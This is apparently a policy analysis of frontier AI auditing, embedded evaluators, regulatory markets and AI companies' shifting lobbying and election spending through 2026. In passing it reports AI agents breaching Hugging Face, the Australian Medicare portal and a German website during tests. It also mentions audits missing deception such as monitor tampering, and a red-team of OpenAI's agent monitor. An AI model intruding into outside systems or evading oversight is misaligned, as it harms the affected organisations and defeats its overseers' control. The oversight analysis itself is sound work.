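Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for lenient terms. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They want someone other than the company to pay for the most demanding audits. A government could arrange this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

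### What the auditor examines

CCIA's Matt Schruers said at the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standard. He is right that this question comes first, though his members might welcome a long debate about it. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, which would stop it from passing merely because it had promised little.

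An auditor can also examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor is right about one part of the company but wrong about the danger from the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor tests a well-protected public model and misses a riskier internal one.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, and the finding goes out of date.
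- Each part is safe in isolation, but the parts are dangerous in combination.
- The company protects its public product well and its training computers badly, so a thief can copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

During the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal hacking test, so an auditor could have approved every safeguard in ChatGPT without learning that the test was dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions. Such an auditor might have asked who had the authority to stop a test and what information would reach them.

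### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. Auditors mostly look for mistakes at the lower levels and also try to rule out deliberate deception at the higher ones. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

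| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
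| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

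At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. Such an auditor might truthfully report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A careless reader could take this to mean that the model cannot help with them. Financial auditors face a similar problem: the public often believes that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud.

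The authors recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think level 4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Audit fees are small for the largest developers. Several million dollars was less than an hour of Anthropic's reported revenue in July 2026. Qualified auditors are much harder to find than the money to pay them, and a thorough audit also takes time from the company's own experts.

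The paper's December 2025 survey found practice well short of level 2. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually worked under confidential contracts, assessed a model once, and paid little attention to how the company was run. Companies sometimes did not name their evaluators. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Even limited testing had been useful, since British and American government institutes had found problems that developers fixed before release.

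In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study therefore avoided the error of testing only the models on sale.

### Who reads the report

Under the accord, only the company's board committee has to receive the auditor's findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else.

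A trade secret may also be the evidence a reader needs to judge a danger. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a rival copy it, but could also help readers understand why the model cheats. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but the company could use this one to suppress bad news.

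Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's own systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

For its pilot study, METR gave each company a private report and let the company decide which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. The companies had no editorial control over the rest, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this, but a company cannot quietly remove an important finding.

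### What follows a bad finding

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked one way AI research could speed up substantially.

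The review shows that an evaluator can publicly contradict a company that gave it access, but METR had no power to make Anthropic revise its report or change its plans. The finding was also relevant only briefly. METR published it on 8 May, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

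Auditors also need a way to respond when a company obstructs them. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence says so in the formal opinion, which can alarm investors and lenders. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also propose a supervisory body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

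These measures would make auditors more reliable, but they would not specify what a company must do about a dangerous model. The accord leaves that decision to the board committee. A law could instead require the company to respond to each serious finding by a deadline, and let a regulator order a correction if the response was inadequate.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would replace the hired auditor with a private regulator that holds a government licence. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. They also think industry bodies have no democratic authority to decide, for example, how much risk people should accept in return for faster innovation. Their solution divides the work:

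1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that they can achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, though the company can choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It may also invent new methods, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
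5. The government audits the private regulators against the outcomes it set.

Developers would have to buy a private regulator's services under this scheme, whereas they could opt out of Ball's by giving up its protection from lawsuits. Clark and Hadfield's earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) specifies that private regulators should all have to meet the government's standard, and should not compete on how far they achieve public goals. They would presumably compete on price and convenience.

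The scheme would work best where the government can count failures. A bank processes millions of transactions, so officials would soon notice a private regulator that tolerated fraud. But AI catastrophes are expected to be very rare. If one private regulator allows a 1 percent chance of disaster each year and a better one allows 0.1 percent, the worse regulator would still have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99 percent for the better one. Officials would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods and near misses, which requires much of the expertise that governments are said to lack.

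Regulatory markets may also have too few customers. A handful of frontier developers could not support many competing regulators, and each regulator would have a strong motive to be lenient because it might not survive losing one of them. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every situation.

Two California bills applied parts of this idea. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and gave certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Certification was optional, as in Ball's scheme, and a developer could choose any certifier the state had approved.

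The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct. Auditors would have been less independent of their clients than under SB 813, because a company could hire anyone on the register. But people who suspected a dishonest audit could have reported it to an official, which they cannot do when a company freely picks its auditor under the accord.

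### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, and his company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.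 More than 200 researchers had meanwhile signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic announced its first detailed arrangement on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

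Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other developers. The evaluation team is separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These restrictions seem better than banning evaluators from working at two companies, since an evaluator who has seen several developers can tell which one has unusually weak safeguards.

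METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compared the assessors' terms and found large differences in access. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article lists come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

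| Company | Evaluator | Work or access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Access close to that of the company's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Partnership at an early stage |
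| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months inside the company | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold some information |
| OpenAI | METR | Access "agreed" with OpenAI | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems | Few details |

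Goodfire's role raises the same problem as Desai's example. Goodfire will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct bad behaviour. If it later judged whether OpenAI's monitoring worked, it would partly be judging its own work.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would probably not contact Apollo.

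OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot programme, but Altman had set a standard by promising access like an employee's, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a company could come close to meeting it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI instead presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible. If the claim is correct, a company can satisfy the accord while choosing which of its employees an outside assessor may interview.

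Evaluators with narrow access can still produce useful findings when they are trying to break something. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and says they will struggle just to read what employees produce. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess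 AI risks*.

Anthropic could fix that by admitting more people. A bigger difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot make the examiners leave. METR's team can publish what it finds, but it cannot order changes, and no law requires Anthropic to let it stay.

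## How companies' positions on regulation have changed

AI companies help determine whether the evaluators embedded in them will ever gain a legal right to stay, because the companies lobby the legislators who would have to grant it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Its chief executive had asked for much the same in 2023, but in between the company opposed a strict California bill and sought relief from state laws. Anthropic has been more consistent, though it has tended to prefer milder versions of bills. Google, Meta and xAI have said less about particular bills, so their lobbying, lawsuits and donations are often better evidence of what they want than their public statements.

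### Requests without a bill

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. In July, Dario Amodei asked the same subcommittee for a system of testing and auditing. Google preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from NIST.

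These requests did not commit the companies to anything, because Congress was not close to passing a bill. OpenAI had been more guarded in Europe, where legislators were already writing the AI Act. In a 2022 paper sent to European officials, which Time magazine published in June 2023, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, a category that would face the act's heavier requirements.

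### SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which gave the companies a specific bill to support or oppose. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training, guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and, from 2026, have an annual outside audit.

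The most important duty was to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage of certain kinds. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This standard applied regardless of what the company had promised, whereas SB 53, which California passed a year later, mostly holds a company to its own framework. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

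OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the federal government should set such rules, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta feared that the bill would deter developers from letting anyone download their models, because they might be held responsible for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, who also owned an AI company, called it a tough call but said California should probably pass the bill.

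Anthropic's position on the bill changed as legislators amended it. In July it said it would support the bill if they made certain changes. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and to drop a proposed new state agency. Legislators removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He added that Anthropic was not certain of this, and he did not endorse the bill.

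A critic could fairly say that Anthropic helped weaken a bill it never quite supported. The state lost some of its power to act before anyone was hurt, which might have been its most useful power in 2026. But Anthropic's letter reached Newsom while most of the industry was urging a veto, and it gave him a reason to sign. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked him to sign, most of them against their employers' position.

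Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI's objection to state action would be more convincing if the company had backed a similarly strong federal bill. The main federal safety bill it endorsed that summer would have firmly established the AI Safety Institute in law, but the institute's testing was voluntary.

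### Preemption in return for voluntary testing

After Trump took office in 2025, the leading companies moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and the race with China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its AI plan that year and opened them with a quotation from Trump about America's "global dominance" (Lehane, 2025).

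OpenAI suggested that companies could volunteer their models for federal testing in return for protection from state laws on frontier model security. According to Insurance Journal, Lehane said that avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the reward for participating. The public would have given up state requirements in exchange for federal testing that a company could decline. Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Altman had proposed licences to another committee two years earlier, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

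The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put into their budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. The Senate voted against it, which was the first defeat for preemption in Congress. Supporters also tried to use the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

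OpenAI then tried to limit what California could do. In a letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so under this proposal it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new. It presented the letter as a defence of start-ups, although SB 53 as passed puts most of its duties on large companies.

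Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Meta called the law a positive step after he signed it. OpenAI now says that it "has supported" SB 53, but it originally opposed the bill, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's claim is accurate for 2026 but misleading about its position in 2025, when its support might have mattered.

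OpenAI also made its critics suspicious that autumn by subpoenaing Encode, a small advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI requested, among other things, the group's communications about the bill. The company said the request was part of its legal fight with Musk, whose side Encode had supported in court. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, saw it as intimidation.

### Who backed which bill

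The table gives positions that the companies or their leaders took themselves. A dash marks an unconfirmed position, which is not necessarily silence.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Supported if amended; later leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Opposed | Wanted preemption; – on this bill | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | – |
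| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported | Asked for exemptions; supported it as law | – | Welcomed it after signing | – |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | – | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | – | Supported | – | – | – |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | – | Supported after passage | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Drafted its own bill | Supported the audits, not the whole bill | – | – | – |

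Anthropic's record is the most favourable to regulation, but legislators had often softened a bill before the company approved of it. In June 2025, when the RAISE Act was stricter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had taken no position on the bill and worried that it was too broad. Anthropic's draft federal law would override some state laws and let officials stop a model only with a judge's consent. A company may have good reasons to prefer narrow laws, and passing one achieves more than having a governor veto a broader bill.

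Of the companies compared here, OpenAI changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047, which included annual audits, but by 2026 it supported audit proposals in Illinois and Congress. Calvin, who had little reason to praise the company, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by its endorsement of the Illinois bill in May (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, a trade group that wants a single national standard. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise for the FRONTIER Act Trahan's office published in July. A trade group's position is weak evidence of any one member's, because a company can disagree privately or let the group oppose a bill that it would rather not oppose publicly itself. The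 dashes in the table are therefore convenient for the companies, since voters can look up OpenAI's change of position but cannot easily find out whether Google's has changed.

In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that the large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). He did not name the companies, and broad agreement on audits does not settle who would pay for them, what they would cover or whether states could require more.

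xAI has gone to court. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It also sued Colorado over the state's AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

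The outcome suited xAI, but its lawsuit may not have caused the change and might not have succeeded in court. Colorado had already delayed the act after other businesses complained. The lawsuit is also consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, since a person can want rules against catastrophes and object to rules on discrimination. His part in the campaign against Trump's order on frontier models in May 2026 is harder to reconcile with that support, because the order concerned dangerous hacking abilities and was voluntary.

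### Money

Lobbying reports show that the newer companies became more active in Washington, but they don't show which side the companies took on each issue. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 across all issues, not just AI.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The amounts below overlap because some rows show what a donor gave and others show what a committee spent.

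| Donor or group | Amount | Recipient or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million spent | Candidates who favour stricter AI rules |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million spent | Candidates who favour light federal rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million given | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million given | Half to Leading the Future, half to Trump's super PAC |
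| Anthropic | $20 million in one gift | A nonprofit linked to Public First, but not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million given | Public First |
| Meta | $65 million planned | State elections |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million spent | Mostly Republicans |

The totals for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which got the first total from Public First itself. The breakdown of the Brockmans' money comes from Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which retells a WIRED report. Musk's donations are weak evidence of his position on AI policy, because he has many other interests in Washington.

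OpenAI says the donations by Greg Brockman, its president, were personal. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the committees as backed by OpenAI. That description is wrong about whose money it was, but many OpenAI employees also saw the gifts as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave company money and barred the recipient from spending it on elections. This restriction is weaker if the nonprofit can use the gift for its other work and free different money for campaigns.

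The two networks' biggest contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, based on election filings. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which helped defeat Bores. OpenAI responded to such criticism with a statement that no outside political group represented its views.

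After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, which the campaign finance experts he interviewed attributed to AI's unpopularity. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won at least 41 of 48 races, while those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. This comparison is nearly useless as a measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

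Donors may care more about access than about any one race. *Stand With the People*, in Common Dreams, cites a report in The Lever that all five members of a House Democratic commission on AI had received outsized support from AI-linked committees, executives or investors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help one of them, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Donors who favour regulation also have a stake in what it says.

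### OpenAI's change in 2026

OpenAI changed its position in two stages, and the press mostly noticed the second. In the first, it stopped trying to avoid state laws and began trying to make them uniform. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism," in which enough large states pass the same law to create a national standard that Congress can later adopt. In May, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. In June, it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal framework based on the state laws.

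By 15 July, OpenAI had expressed support for safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane warned that states that added further requirements risked "policy creep", and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also called many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would have frozen state laws for three years, worthy of support.

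Less than two months later, in August, OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other people's systems. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), it asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national rules before adjourning in December. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also said governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

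In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills: SB 813 on independent assessors, AB 1405 on auditors, and two others on children's use of chatbots and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It admitted that it had not endorsed some of them before. In July, Lehane had wanted to keep states out of the kind of technical assessment that SB 813 sets up. He still preferred a federal version but now thought California could help in the meantime.

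OpenAI endorsed the four bills after the legislature had already passed them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of OpenAI's post, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, or the day before, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI therefore risked almost nothing by supporting those two. Support in the spring, while legislators were still negotiating, would have been much better evidence that its views had changed.

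On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had called for compulsory audits in general terms in July, but now it endorsed them in a specific bill. It supported only parts of the act, and a company could support the audits and still oppose the penalties or the power to suspend a model.

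Stanciuc is sceptical of the September post and observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's list resembles what it was already doing or planning, including monitoring and checks before a model is used more widely inside the company. Such rules could cost its competitors more than they cost OpenAI. But they would not obviously hurt start-ups, because Lehane asked Congress to exempt all but a handful of well-resourced developers.

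OpenAI's conduct that week is a more serious problem. Lehane wrote that companies should have to give affected parties "prompt written notice" when a model in development breaks through their security. OpenAI had recorded its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal at least four weeks earlier, and it emailed the Australian agency the day after Lehane wrote this. Reuters also reported that company officials had known for weeks, but not disclosed, that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. OpenAI was asking for a law that it would have struggled to obey. The request may have been insincere, or OpenAI may have learned from its own failure how badly companies need such a law.

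### Which explanations fit the timing

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI supported | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| May | Illinois's bill, with compulsory audits | Preemption had failed twice in Congress |
| 15 July | Matching state laws and compulsory federal audits | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it did not know this yet |
| August | A stronger SB 53 | The breach was public, and it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
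| 9 September | Mandatory national rules and four more California bills | Astra was on sale, and reporters had found more incidents |
| 15 September | The FRONTIER Act's audits | Newsom had signed two of the bills |

The 2026 incidents cannot explain the first stage. OpenAI accepted compulsory audits in May and described its federal plan on 15 July, five days before it connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Some staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but by OpenAI's account that information was poorly shared, so it probably did not influence the policy team.

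The incidents explain the second stage much better. OpenAI's July list did not include monitoring models during tests or notifying organisations that the models attack. OpenAI asked for both after the breach, and both requests correspond to what had gone wrong in it.

**New capabilities** are OpenAI's own explanation. Lehane attributes the new endorsements to "the recent jump in capabilities". His emphasis on AI that helps to build its successors fits this explanation, since the Hugging Face breach had little to do with that kind of AI. The timing doesn't show whether new capabilities or the breach caused the change, because OpenAI announced its finding about Astra's hacking ability less than three weeks after the breach became public. The two causes also overlap, as a weaker model could not have carried out the attack. But new capabilities could explain a change at almost any time, because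 models improved every year from 2023 to 2026, and in 2025 OpenAI responded by asking for fewer state rules.

Fear of differing state laws is the explanation that best fits the first stage. OpenAI stated this concern in March 2025, August 2025 and July 2026, and Politico describes the state campaign as a backup for a federal effort that was failing. OpenAI's aim of having one set of rules hardly changed in this period. When Congress would not preempt state laws with light federal rules, OpenAI tried to get moderate rules by persuading states to copy each other.

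This fear explains OpenAI's position in September less well, since SB 813 and AB 1405 gave California rules that other states did not have. Lehane wrote that making laws consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place". A skeptic could respond that OpenAI had nothing to gain by opposing bills that had already passed. The revised FRONTIER Act is a better test of a company's motives because it would let stricter state laws survive. A company should dislike that change if it mainly wants uniform rules, but should be able to accept it if it mainly wants stronger ones.

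**Employee pressure** is the best-documented explanation, but most of the evidence concerns the donations. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that on 1 June Kwon showed staff a draft of OpenAI's statement about political groups. Ten days after the company published it, Brockman told employees that Leading the Future had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that he wrote that he felt "terrible" about its effect on them. The committee had expected the second $25 million by the end of March, so he may already have been hesitating. In July, some OpenAI employees promised a total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival committee.

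The evidence that employees changed OpenAI's position on bills is weaker. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" shows that concern among AI companies' staff had become public, but Lehane's September post does not mention the letter. Executives who had changed their minds for other reasons would also have found such a letter useful. Employees had asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 two years earlier, and OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. If staff had more influence in 2026, it may be because the incidents had made their warnings harder to dismiss.

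Approaching share offerings are the hardest explanation to test. In its report on the September post, Reuters noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. An offering might lead a company to seek clear rules and a responsible image, or to avoid new costs and liabilities, so the timing proves little. The offerings also don't explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 a year before OpenAI asked to strengthen it.

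Voters did not go to the polls until 3 November, so the elections could have influenced OpenAI only through its expectations about the results. By summer OpenAI could see that AI was unpopular and that its president's donations were hurting the company. But a well-funded campaign had also beaten Bores, which was a reason to think opposing regulation still worked. If Congress had acted before December, as OpenAI asked, the outgoing Republican majority would have written the law. A company would want a law that soon if it feared a stricter Democratic bill later or if it thought the danger was urgent.

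## Should a company accept binding oversight before it has to?

A company's motives for asking for regulation don't determine whether asking is a good idea. OpenAI may have changed its position in 2026 out of self-interest and still have been right about the law it wanted. A company can accept oversight early by supporting a law before Congress passes it or by submitting to outside control that no law requires. Arguments for one often don't support the other.

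### The arguments for moving early

The most familiar argument for binding oversight is that it also binds a company's rivals. A statute makes racing less attractive to every company, so a careful one has less reason to fear that others will exploit its restraint. Dario Amodei holds a strong version of this view. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The argument holds only if the law covers every rival that matters and is enforced. It also supports lobbying for a law but not volunteering for oversight, because a company that volunteers binds only itself.

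A company that accepts binding oversight voluntarily may gain credibility. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can benefit from giving up the freedom to back down, because the other side then takes the position seriously. Similarly, customers, recruits and officials have more reason to trust a company that can't easily abandon a safeguard than one that only promises to keep it. Anthropic lost some of this credibility when it dropped its pause commitment. This argument holds only if outsiders can see how firmly the company is bound.

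Early compliance can also show regulators what works, because a company that tries out a rule before it becomes law can report what it costs and where it fails. Karnofsky hoped safety frameworks would do this. It assumes that the company tries out something like the eventual rule and shares the results honestly. Mowshowitz gives a reason for doubt in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that a company can therefore have one document for the law and another "for real". If so, legislators who study the Responsible Scaling Policy may learn little about the framework that California can enforce.

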